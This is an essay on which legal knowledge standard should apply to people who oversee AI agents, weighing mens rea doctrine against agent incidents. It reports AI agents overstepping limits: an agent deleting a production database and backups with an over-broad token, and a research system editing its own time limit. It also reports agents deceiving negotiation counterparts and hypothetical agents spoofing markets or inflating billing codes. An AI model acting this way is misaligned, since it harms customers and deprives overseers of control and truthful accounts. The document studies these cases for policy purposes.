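# Which knowledge standard should apply to people who oversee AI agents

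## What overseers of AI agents do and what a knowledge standard decides

A knowledge standard is a rule that fixes what a person must have known, suspected or been able to know before they can be held accountable for a harm. Lawyers have argued about such rules for centuries under the name mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), the mental element of an offence. The same question now arises for people who supervise AI agents. When an agent deletes a database or pays the wrong account, its supervisor did not type the command and may not have read it. Whether the supervisor is accountable for the loss can depend on whether a legislator, regulator or employer has chosen to judge them by what they actually knew, what risk they consciously ignored, or what a reasonable person in their place would have known.

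An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of coding agents in a computational biology laboratory, describes how agents work. A user states a goal in plain language, a language model turns it into a plan, and a layer of software carries out the plan using the files, tools and accounts the agent can reach. Because the agent also chooses the procedure, the user delegates discretion as well as labour, and the procedure can drift from what the user wanted. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research in 2024, some experiments overran their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

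The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work, and the developer is the organisation that builds the agent or the model behind it. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to approve, monitor or review what the agent does. Overseers are common, but few agent actions ought to worry them. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the developer Anthropic sampled nearly a million agent actions on its own platform. It estimated that 73% had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible.

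### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Before an agent acts, an overseer can allow or refuse the action. This usually happens through an approval prompt, where the agent stops, shows a command and waits for permission. Some products also ask for approval of a whole plan. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be right, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate proves little about any single approval.

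People are also approving fewer of the routine actions that agents take. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated classifier checks each action instead of the user. Manual approval returns only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

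During the work, an overseer can watch and interrupt. Users shift towards this method as they gain experience. In data from before the default changed, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for beginners. So they were still supervising, though we can't tell from the interruption rate what they missed.

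Monitoring works best when the overseer has a cue to look for. The lead researcher in the biology laboratory used a plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines did not move in opposite directions, an earlier step in the analysis had gone wrong. But the plot would still have looked fine if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which is an easy mistake to make when data pass between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers.

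An overseer can audit the records after the work is done, but the records are long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Auditing catches faults that checking only the result would miss. One agent in the laboratory had to average the movement of a group of flies but used a single fly instead, and its result fell within the permitted margin of error by luck. The team found out only by retracing the agent's steps. An audit comes too late to prevent harm such as a deleted database.

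Authors define the boundaries between these tasks differently. Passi and Singh class mid-run approval as monitoring. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for operational measures before or during an action and reserves "oversight" for later review and for governance. Rule drafters would do better to name the task (approve this command, watch this session, review this log) than to rely on the word "oversight" alone.

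Any of the three tasks can be nominal, meaning that the oversight exists on paper but the person does not or cannot detect and stop harmful actions. Oversight is real when the person has the means to do both and regularly uses them. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done.

### Who may have to answer

Sometimes no person approved the action that caused the harm, so there is no approver to blame. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had been working in a test environment and ran into a problem with credentials. It then used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but carried broad permissions, as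 Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports. PocketOS's founder complained that the cloud provider's set-up allowed the deletion without confirmation. The provider said it had restored the data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The candidates in a case like this include any approver, the person who set the agent's permissions, the manager who decided how many agents one employee would supervise, the deployer and the developer. They know different things. An approver sees one command at a time, while whoever set the permissions can know the worst that any command could do. The deployer may have incident reports from across the firm, and the developer has test results that no customer could produce.

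The roles often overlap. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In those cases, the person who approves the agent's actions also sets its permissions. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose agent destroyed a live website and its database, wrote that he had "over-relied" on it and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out changes from start to finish. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) discusses his account alongside Amazon's, which attributed an outage to "user error" after its engineers had let an AI coding tool make changes. Prosecutors have also focused on the person closest to the machine. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, they charged the backup driver and declined to charge the company. Just Security's *Artificial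 Guilt* uses this contrast to illustrate how hard it is to hold the makers of autonomous technology responsible.

### The ladder of fault

Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The most influential ranking in the United States comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal law that first appeared in 1962. Its drafters boiled some eighty overlapping terms down to five levels, as Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a guide for the US Congress, explains. Applied to an overseer, they look like this:

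| Rung | What the accuser must prove about the mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person wanted the result | An engineer approves a deletion in order to hurt the customer |
| Knowledge | The person was aware that the result was practically certain, whether or not they wanted it | An engineer reads the command, sees that it will erase live data, and approves it to finish on time |
| Recklessness | The person was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead | An engineer suspects that the command may touch live data and approves it without checking |
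| Negligence | The person was unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it | An engineer never considers the possibility, though the name of the server was on the screen |
| Strict liability | Nothing | An engineer checks with care, a fault that nobody could have seen causes the deletion, and the engineer must pay anyway |

Recklessness differs from negligence in requiring that the engineer was aware of the danger. The harm need not be likely. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a motorist speeding through a crowded area, who may be reckless even if the chance of hitting anyone is far below one half. Proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so an engineer who knew exactly what would happen cannot defeat a charge of recklessness by arguing that the harm was certain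 and therefore not a "risk". If a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, the Code requires recklessness by default.

Negligence under the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. This corresponds to what many courts call gross negligence, a failure serious enough that the criminal law may punish it. In a civil claim for damages, an ordinary lapse is usually enough.

The dispute about overseers concerns the three standards between intent and strict liability. Under an actual awareness standard, overseers answer only for what they knew. Under a recklessness standard, they also answer for serious and unjustified risks that they noticed and took anyway. Under an objective reasonableness standard, they answer for falling short of what a reasonable person in their position would have known or done, whatever they themselves had in mind. Intent is seldom the issue, since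 an overseer who wants the harm is a saboteur. Legislators could also choose strict liability, which would make the overseer's knowledge irrelevant.

### Different sanctions, different standards

Prison, damages, the loss of a professional licence and dismissal affect a person very differently, and a society can attach a different knowledge standard to each. The main US water-pollution law sets several standards within a single section. Under the EPA's *Clean Water Act Section 309*, an illegal discharge can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day with no proof of any state of mind. If the polluter was negligent, a first conviction can bring up to one year in prison. A knowing violation carries up to three years. The maximum rises to fifteen years if the person also knows that the violation puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and for that last element an individual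 is responsible "only for actual awareness or actual belief that he possessed". The criminal provisions expressly cover responsible corporate officers, so the worker who physically released the pollution is not the only possible defendant.

The same arrangement could work for AI agents. A legislature might reserve prison for overseers who were at least reckless, leave compensation to the ordinary law of negligence, and let employers retrain or reassign people for lapses that carry no legal liability. A critic who says it is cruel to jail an engineer for a moment's inattention may not disagree with one who says the customer must get its money back, because the first is talking about prison and the second about compensation.

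### What the overseer has to know about

A standard that requires an overseer to "know" must specify what the overseer has to know. The Model Penal Code applies mental requirements separately to a person's conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. Foster gives the example of an old offence of knowingly killing a house pigeon, for which the prosecutor must normally prove the defendant knew both that they were killing something and that it was a house pigeon. Legislators can also deliberately set different requirements for different elements. Under one clause of the Clean Water Act, a person must "knowingly" put a pollutant into a sewer, but it is enough that they "reasonably should have known" it could cause injury.

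Someone supervising an AI agent can have at least three kinds of knowledge. They may know about a specific action, having read the command and understood that it will delete live data. They may instead know of a general risk, such as that agents sometimes issue destructive commands among hundreds of harmless ones. Or they may know something about their own conduct, such as that they stopped reading the prompts twenty minutes ago and have been clicking through them ever since.

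The outcome of a case can depend on which fact the overseer must have known. Under the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. An overseer who knows that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous is not aware of a high probability that the prompt on the screen is dangerous. This general knowledge therefore does not count as knowledge about that prompt, although it may be enough for recklessness. An overseer who becomes aware of their own lapse learns a good deal about how reliable their approval is, but nothing about the command they approved.

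Loosely drafted rules obscure what an overseer must know to break them. Suppose a company forbids staff to "knowingly approve a harmful action". The Code's drafters would apply "knowingly" to the harm as well as the approval, so an overseer who never reads anything could never break the rule. To cover that overseer, the company has to write the rule around something the overseer does know, for example by forbidding staff to approve an action when they know they have not read it.

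### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a software company supervises four coding agents at once. The engineer approves the session's 61st approval prompt 1.4 seconds after it appears. The approved command deletes a customer database, causing a loss of $400,000. A month earlier, a company memo had warned staff about this kind of deletion.

The engineer is fictional, but the working conditions are ordinary. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes human review of every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or many run in parallel, and in Anthropic's experiment most paid testers approved a dangerous command the researchers had planted. The details of the case concern different things the engineer may have known. The 1.4 seconds are evidence of whether the engineer understood this command, the memo is evidence that they knew of the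 general risk, and the sixty earlier prompts bear on what they knew about their own attention.

Under the actual awareness standard, the engineer is accountable only if they knew, when they approved the command, that it would delete the customer database. Under the recklessness standard, the engineer is accountable if they were aware of a serious and unjustified risk that the command was destructive and approved it anyway. Under the objective reasonableness standard, the engineer is accountable if a reasonable engineer with the same four agents, memo and screen would have stopped to read the command, regardless of what this engineer was thinking.

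## Liability only for what the overseer actually knew

An actual awareness standard needs a definition of knowledge, because people hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. The engineer who approved the 61st prompt may have been certain that the command would delete a customer database, thought it likely, or briefly wondered whether it would. Legislators disagree about which of these counts as knowledge.

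### How sure a person must be

The *Model Penal Code* requires practical certainty about results, but only awareness that a circumstance exists. If the engineer realises that the server holds live data but expects a backup to survive, they know that the data are live but not that the customer will lose them for good.

The Code's high-probability rule applies only to the existence of a fact, so it does not lower the standard for knowledge of results. Its exception for people who actually believe that the fact does not exist protects those who make honest mistakes, even careless ones. An engineer who sees "production" in the server's name, but sincerely takes it for an old label on a test machine, does not know that the data are live. The exception does not protect an engineer who knows that the data are live but has never heard that deleting them is an offence, because the Code does not normally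 require knowledge of the law.

Some American states require more confidence. In North Dakota, a person acts knowingly only if they know or have a firm belief "unaccompanied by substantial doubt", according to a memorandum from the state's legislature. Missouri's legislators copied the Code's basic definition but deliberately left out the high-probability rule. A Missouri appeals court therefore treated awareness of a high probability as proof of recklessness only, according to Lexplug's summary of *State v. Nations*. An engineer who put the chance of live data at 80% would probably count as knowing under the Code but would not in Missouri.

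Drafters should be careful with the word "wilfully". Just Security explains that in some regulated fields, such as export controls, prosecutors can prove that someone acted wilfully only by showing that the person knew the act was unlawful. Under the Code, the same word usually requires only knowledge of the facts.

### What the defendant believed at the time

When a command or rule is ambiguous, a court has to decide whose reading counts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously decided this for the False Claims Act, a federal law against cheating the government, in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, had to bill public health programmes at their "usual and customary" prices. The plaintiffs alleged that the chains had reported high retail prices while selling many drugs to most cash customers at a discount. An appeals court ruled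 for the chains, reasoning that a sensible person could have taken the phrase to mean retail prices, so the chains' own beliefs did not matter.

The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that liability under the Act depends on what defendants believed when they submitted a claim, and that a defence they think of later does not help them. The justices did not decide whether the chains had believed their claims to be false, but sent the cases back to the lower courts with evidence for a jury to consider. Safeway had allegedly charged $10 for a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug in 94% of its cash sales, while reporting prices as high as $108. Emails between SuperValu executives described their discount scheme as a "stealthy approach".

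Government lawyers quickly used the ruling against the health insurer Cigna, attaching the whole opinion to the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023). In the opinion, Thomas gives the example of a driver who passes a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The driver might have no idea what the limit is. But if a police officer told the driver that morning that anything over 50 mph was unreasonable, and all the other cars are doing 48, the driver can hardly defend going 80 by arguing that someone else might have understood the sign differently.

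A test of the defendant's own beliefs can therefore be harsher than an objective one. If the engineer read the command and believed it would delete live data, it is no defence that a reasonable colleague might have misread the server's name. The company's memo could serve the same role as the police officer, since the engineer may have learned from it to recognise a command that would puzzle a newcomer. This applies only if the engineer read both the memo and the command.

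However, SuperValu does not support limiting liability to actual knowledge. Congress defined "knowingly" in the False Claims Act to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well. The decision supports examining the defendant's own state of mind, which may show conscious risk-taking as well as knowledge.

### Why limit blame to what people knew

The moral argument for this standard is that people should be punished only for what they choose to do. The legal philosopher Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, gives the example of someone who punches what they think is a pillow but is actually a person. The puncher may escape conviction for assault because they did not choose to hit anyone. Likewise, an overseer who did not know that a command was destructive did not choose the destruction, and at most chose to work fast.

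People also deserve fair warning. Overseers who know the crucial fact can refuse at that moment, but if they are judged by what they should have noticed, they may learn what that was only at trial. American constitutional law partly reflects this idea. According to an article on Mondaq about crimes by AI agents, due process generally bars criminal punishment without "some form of personal blameworthiness", and a mere "responsible relation" to the wrongdoer is not enough. This gives overseers only limited protection, because carelessness is also a form of personal blame, and American courts already convict corporate officers of food and drug misdemeanours without proof that they knew about the violation.

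The standard also shields junior staff from blame for systems they could not understand. The biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied found one agent's error only by retracing the agent's steps, which a new employee might have had neither the skill nor the time to do. Under an actual awareness standard, that employee is not liable, and nobody has to decide how much a reasonable novice would have understood. But the same rule protects a senior engineer who could have understood every command and did not look.

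All three arguments are strongest when the sanction is prison, and much weaker when an employer only wants to retrain a reviewer.

### The prompt nobody read

A pure actual awareness standard protects overseers who don't read the prompts, because they don't know what is in them. The engineer's best evidence would be the 1.4 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read and understand the command. A colleague who studied the same command for half a minute, hesitated and then approved it would give a prosecutor some evidence of knowledge. Sarch describes the general danger that if ignorance were always an excuse, people would have a reason to stay oblivious while they committed crimes.

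Jurors do not have to believe an overseer who claims ignorance. They can infer knowledge from conduct, as judges must when they consider contempt proceedings against lawyers who filed false citations. A message telling a colleague "this one looks nasty" would undermine the engineer's claim. But if an overseer really did not read the prompt, better evidence only confirms that they did not know.

Courts have repaired this weakness with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid confirming what they think is probably true as if they knew it. In 1882 an American judge told a jury that it was a "great misapprehension" to think that a man could close his eyes to information and then plead ignorance. Sarch gives the modern example of a car company's chief executive who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. When advisers offer to investigate, the chief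 executive tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the subject again.

The Supreme Court set out the current test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces in full. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a French company's deep fryer for sale to American retailers, using a model bought in Hong Kong that carried no US patent markings. It hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not mention that the design was a copy, and the lawyer missed the French company's patent. The French company sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe, which requires knowing that the induced acts infringe a patent.

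Justice Samuel Alito's opinion for the Court gives two requirements for wilful blindness:

1. The defendant must personally believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The lower court had applied a lower standard, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk that a patent existed. Alito rejected it because a known risk may be well short of a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without making any effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, because Alito could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

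The second requirement, deliberate avoidance, is less settled than Alito's summary suggests. Simons (2022) notes that the Model Penal Code does not require it, and argues that *United States v. Heredia*, a leading decision of the federal appeals court for the western states, does not really require it either. Sarch, however, reads *Heredia* as approving both requirements. A drafter who wants to require deliberate avoidance should therefore write it into the rule.

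Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter in Global-Tech, objected to treating wilful blindness as knowledge. A person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false, and Kennedy did not see how such a person could be said to know it. He also thought that judges should not stretch a statute that requires knowledge to cover a different state of mind, even an equally bad one. A legislature can meet that second objection by writing wilful blindness into the statute, as Congress did in the False Claims Act.

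### Overseers who click out of habit

Suppose an engineer believes that an agent's clean-up script will probably erase customer records. They switch off the display of full commands so that nobody can later show that they saw the commands, and then approve the script. Like Pentalpha, the engineer meets both requirements for wilful blindness.

Most people who click through prompts have approved dozens of harmless commands and expect the next one to be harmless too. A habitual click is still an act in law. The Code excludes reflexes and convulsions, but it counts movements that come from a person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". However, someone who clicks out of habit does not believe that anything is wrong.

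Knowing the general risk does not give an overseer that belief about any one prompt, though the chance of approving an irreversible action grows over a long day. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. If each action independently carried that chance, a person who approved 300 of them unread would have about a 91% chance of letting through at least one irreversible action, though many of these, such as sending an email, do no harm. An overseer could know that something irreversible will probably get through today and still lack the belief about a particular deletion that an offence of knowingly deleting a customer's data requires.

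Habitual inattention also does not easily meet the second requirement. Sarch notes that someone who meant to investigate but forgot, or was distracted, is ignorant through inadvertence or negligence. Judges disagree about how much more than that is required. Most ask whether the person aimed to stay ignorant. Some suggest it is enough that the person knew their conduct would keep them ignorant. Sarch prefers this reading, and an engineer who is well aware that they have stopped reading might qualify under it. Several federal appeals courts have set a stricter test, requiring that the person stayed ignorant in order to have a defence later, which would not cover someone who clicks quickly to get home on time.

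The results for four kinds of overseer look like this under Global-Tech:

| What the overseer does | Believes that this command is probably destructive | Deliberately avoids finding out | Wilfully blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves hundreds of prompts by habit | No | Rarely | No |
| Means to check a worrying command, takes a phone call and forgets | Perhaps | No | No |
| Thinks that a command probably deletes live data, has no way to check, and approves it | Yes | No | No |
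| Thinks the same, hides the details from view, and approves it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Global-Tech and the Model Penal Code differ on the third overseer. Under the Code, this overseer may count as knowing that the data are live, because they are aware of a high probability that this is so. Sarch considers this a mistake and would call it recklessness, since the overseer took a risk but could not investigate and made no effort to stay ignorant. Sarch also thinks the Code leaves out some people it should cover. Someone who sees a 30% to 40% chance of a crime and carefully avoids learning more is wilfully ignorant in the ordinary sense, even though they do not think the crime highly probable. Sarch suggests that the necessary level of suspicion may depend on how much harm is at stake. For overseers, a modest suspicion about a command to wipe a hospital's records could then be enough, while the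 same suspicion about a test file would not.

### When ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Courts usually justify the doctrine by asserting that the wilfully ignorant are as culpable as those who know. Sarch tests this claim by imagining two people who do the same thing in the same circumstances, except that one knows the crucial fact and the other is wilfully ignorant of it. If the wilfully ignorant person is at least as culpable as the one who knows, the law has a reason to treat them alike.

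Comparing the defendant with a person in the same position matters. Sarch describes a secretary who knowingly helps with a fraud because her boss bullies her into it. She is guilty, but not very blameworthy. If her level of blame were enough to convict any defendant, courts could convict a slightly careless accountant of knowingly assisting a client's fraud. That accountant is plainly less culpable than one who knew about the fraud and helped under no pressure.

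Sarch concludes that wilful ignorance is only sometimes as bad as knowledge. As the *Review of Criminally Ignorant* explains, it is as bad when the person culpably violates a "duty to reasonably inform oneself", and less bad when they had a justification or an excuse for not finding out. Kennedy had raised a similar doubt with the example of a defence lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying. An overseer's obvious excuse is workload. If the employer assigned four agents to one engineer and set a pace that left no time to read, the engineer's ignorance was partly the employer's decision. An engineer who had time to read but turned off the display does not have that excuse.

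*Beyond Willful Ignorance* (Sarch 2017) argues that the criminal law has too few tools against accountants, lawyers and other professionals who recklessly let themselves remain ignorant of their clients' frauds. Under its proposed "Iterated Reckless Ignorance Principle", repeated reckless failures to find out could substitute for knowledge when they are as culpable as knowing. This comes closer to covering the habitual clicker than anything in Global-Tech. An overseer who realises day after day that unread commands may be touching customer data, and carries on each time, might be as blameworthy as one who knew. But the principle is a proposal for reform, and because it requires recklessness, it would still not cover an overseer whose habit is so settled that the danger no longer crosses their mind.

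### When no person made the plan

In the cases so far, the crucial fact was on the overseer's screen, whether or not they read it. But an agent can also commit what would be a crime by following a plan that no human formed or saw. Many offences require guilty knowledge, which lawyers call "scienter", and in such a case there may be no one who has it.

The Mondaq article gives the example of a small securities firm that lets an agent trade when its human traders are away. The firm programs the agent to obey securities law. Nobody at the firm knows that the agent's training material includes a version of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress made "spoofing" explicitly illegal. Spoofing means placing bids or offers with the intent to cancel them before execution, which lets the trader manipulate the market. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and spoofs extensively. A person who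 knowingly did the same could face ten years in prison. At this firm, prosecutors could show at most that someone was negligent in training or checking the agent, and negligence is not enough for the offence. They could not prove wilful blindness either, because nobody suspected that the legal text was out of date.

Adding an overseer to the example might not close the gap. Suppose a trader watches the agent's orders appear and sees many of them cancelled. Honest traders cancel orders too. An order is a spoof if it is placed with the intent to cancel it, and here the agent had that intent, if "intent" is the right word. The trader would have to infer the agent's strategy from the pattern of orders, or read it in a log, to know that anything illegal was happening.

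The same article describes a hospital agent that was told to maximise receipts and stay within the law, but raised income by assigning inflated billing codes. Health care fraud requires that a person act "knowingly and willfully", so again no employee meets the standard. A charge against the hospital may also fail, because corporate guilt usually depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, although courts sometimes combine what different employees knew.

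In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay want to look earlier, at the decision to deploy the agent. They ran 100 negotiations between AI agents and found that the agents consistently misrepresented their position, for example by claiming budget ceilings that were not in their instructions. They argue that deployers who know agents behave this way cannot treat a deceptive strategy as a pure accident, and that courts may infer guilty knowledge when a deployer declines to run available stress tests.

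The evidence supports the first argument better than the second. Knowing that agents sometimes deceive is awareness of a risk, which falls under recklessness. Declining a test looks more like the indifference that Alito found insufficient, unless the deployer already believed that the agent was probably breaking the law and skipped the test to avoid finding out. A firm could meet that description if it canceled an audit the day after a trader reported strange orders, but not if it had never thought of testing.

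An actual awareness standard applies once someone discovers the plan. If the trader reads the agent's log on Tuesday and restarts the agent on Wednesday, they act with knowledge. The case is harder if they leave it running, because under the Model Penal Code a failure to act is criminal only if the offence expressly covers it or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. A legislature that chose this standard would therefore need to give overseers a legal duty to stop an agent when they learn what it is doing.

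## Liability for consciously ignoring a risk

A recklessness standard holds overseers accountable for dangers they noticed and ignored. It covers an engineer who suspects that a command deletes live data, has no way to check, and approves it anyway. The standard applies even if the engineer is far from certain and has not tried to stay ignorant. The backup driver in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment, an offence that requires recklessness in Arizona.

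The standard does not cover people who never think of the danger. Overseers who click through prompts by habit are hard to classify, because most know that agents can do damage but are not thinking about it when they click.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant was aware of a risk, that the risk was substantial, that nothing justified taking it, and that disregarding it was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the defendant's situation.

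Only awareness depends entirely on the defendant's own mind. The Code does not say how clearly the person must have had the risk in mind. Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, asks whether awareness should include "latent" knowledge, which a person could recall with a moment's thought. An engineer who read the company's memo a month ago may have that kind of knowledge.

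The Code sets no percentage for a "substantial" risk, and other legal systems word the threshold differently. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*, South Australia requires awareness of a substantial risk for some offences against the person. In Tasmania, the test is whether the defendant foresaw the event as a possible consequence, and whether an ordinary person would have foreseen it too.

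Even a large risk can be justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the Code's reporter, in which a surgeon may perform an operation that will probably be fatal, provided the patient has no safer chance. An overseer who approves a command unread usually gains only time. Suppose one prompt in a thousand would cause a $400,000 loss, and careful reading would catch one dangerous command in ten. Reading a prompt prevents an average loss of $40. If reading takes an engineer half a minute at $100 an hour, it costs 83 cents, so skipping it is hard to justify. But if only one prompt in a million is that dangerous, reading prevents an average loss of four cents and is not worth the time.

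The court judges the risk based on what the defendant knew. An engineer who knows the company backs up the database every hour takes a smaller risk than one who knows it has no backups. But defendants do not decide what counts as reasonable, so an engineer who sincerely thinks speed matters more than customers' data can still be reckless.

### The English experiment with an objective test

English judges disagreed for almost fifty years about whether a person can be reckless without noticing the risk. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a man tore a gas meter off a wall to steal from it, and the escaping gas harmed a neighbour. The prosecution had to prove that he acted "maliciously". The appeal court held that this required him to have foreseen the particular kind of harm and taken the risk anyway.

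Later judges stretched this test to convict people who seemed to deserve it. In *R v Parker* (1977), discussed in Crosby's *Recklessness* (2008), a man broke a telephone. The court reasoned that if he had not foreseen the damage, he had closed his mind to an obvious risk. In another case, the court required the risk to have entered the defendant's mind, even if he had then "suppressed it or driven it out". Crosby points out that people can suppress a thought only if they have had it, and suspects that Parker never thought about the telephone.

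The House of Lords, then the highest British court, openly broadened the test in *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis v Caldwell*, decided in 1981 and reported in 1982. Caldwell had got drunk and set fire to a hotel whose owner he had a grudge against. Lord Diplock said that a person who creates an obvious risk of damaging property is reckless if they either recognise some risk and go ahead or give the possibility no thought. The risk had to be obvious to an "ordinary prudent individual".

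Diplock thought that jurors could not reliably tell whether someone had thought of a risk, and should not have to try. He also thought that a man too enraged or drunk to consider a risk was as blameworthy as one who considered it and hoped to be lucky. He approved an earlier judge's view that people "know" what is stored in their brains and available when needed. Every driver knows in this sense that careless driving causes accidents. Under *Caldwell*, the engineer who never thought about the 61st prompt could be reckless if an ordinary prudent person would have seen the danger.

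Academics soon noticed that the test did not seem to cover people who considered whether there was a risk and wrongly decided there was none. This gap would make some sense for overseers, since an engineer who studied a command and wrongly judged it safe would not be liable. But no defendant ever used it successfully. In a 1987 case, an appeal court held that a man who thought he had reduced the risk as far as possible was still reckless, because he knew some risk remained.

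The test's treatment of people who could not have seen the danger did more to discredit it. In *Elliott v C* (1983), judges ruled against a girl with learning difficulties because a reasonable person would have seen the risk she created, regardless of whether she could have seen it herself.

Twenty years later, the House of Lords abandoned the test in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised it might spread, but the judge had to apply *Caldwell*, and the jury convicted them. The Lords allowed their appeal. According to Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a set of case reports, they held that Diplock had misread the statute and that conviction of a serious crime should depend on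 a culpable state of mind. They also held that it was neither moral nor just to convict someone, least of all a child, because of what another person would have realised. Under the new test, defendants are reckless only if they were aware of a risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to them.

The Lords could have kept an objective test and compared children with other children of the same age. Lord Bingham objected that courts would still convict people without a culpable state of mind, and that the change would replace one misreading of the statute with another. He added that courts would have to make a similar allowance for people with mental disabilities and then decide which other characteristics counted.

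Crosby finds the last of these objections weak, because courts already make such judgements elsewhere in criminal law. She would ask why the defendant gave the risk no thought. A man bent on revenge would be reckless, while one distracted because his child had been hurt would not. Among overseers, her question would distinguish an engineer who stopped reading to watch a film from one dealing with an emergency involving a second agent.

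She also argues that *R v G* did not stop judges from stretching the idea of awareness. In *Booth v CPS* (2006), a man ran across a road and damaged a car. His lawyer argued that if he had thought of any risk, it was the risk of injuring himself. The court upheld his conviction because the magistrates were entitled to find that he had closed his mind to the risk of damage. A court that wanted to punish a careless overseer could use the same reasoning. *R v G* itself concerned serious crime, and Lord Rodger, one of the judges, accepted that a broader test might suit some offences. It is therefore a strong argument against jailing an overseer who noticed nothing, but a much weaker one against retraining them.

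### Recklessness as a compromise

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted recklessness as a middle position in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician, and Colorado convicted him of stalking. The state courts had asked how a reasonable person would understand the messages, without considering whether Counterman understood them as threatening.

Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected that objective test. SCOTUSblog reports that she reasoned people would keep quiet about harmless things if a misunderstanding could send them to jail. Requiring proof of the speaker's own state of mind makes it harder to convict people who really make threats, but the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* explains that the Court accepted this drawback to protect lawful speech.

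The Court required only recklessness, not intent or knowledge, because it considered a "deliberate decision to endanger another" culpable enough (quoted in LegiSource, *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law*, 2024). Five justices joined this reasoning in full. Justices Thomas and Barrett dissented (Willamette Law Online, *Counterman v. Colorado*, 2023).

A legislature faces a similar trade-off with overseers. If it punishes them for risks they should have noticed, some may refuse harmless commands or turn down the job. If it punishes only those who knew a command would cause harm, overseers who consciously ignore a risk to customers' data will escape liability. But Kagan's argument relies on the First Amendment's protection of speech, and there is no constitutional right to approve a shell command. Legislators can learn from how the case reaches a compromise,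 but they could reasonably strike a different balance for overseers.

### Which risk the overseer must be aware of

The Code requires awareness of a risk that the harm described in the offence will result, but one can describe that risk broadly (agents sometimes issue destructive commands) or narrowly (this command may be destructive). Almost every informed user who skips a prompt is aware of the broad risk, but almost nobody who clicks by habit is aware of the narrow one, so whether these users meet the requirement depends on which description the law uses.

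A legislator could also choose a description between these two. The table shows whom each would cover, assuming that the risk was substantial and unjustified:

| What the overseer must be aware of | Informed user who clicks by habit | User who notices something odd and approves without checking | New user whom nobody has warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents sometimes issue destructive commands | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
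| This agent can reach live data, and I have not checked this command | Covered if they realise both at the time | Covered if they know what the agent can reach | Covered only if they know what the agent can reach |
| This command may be destructive | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

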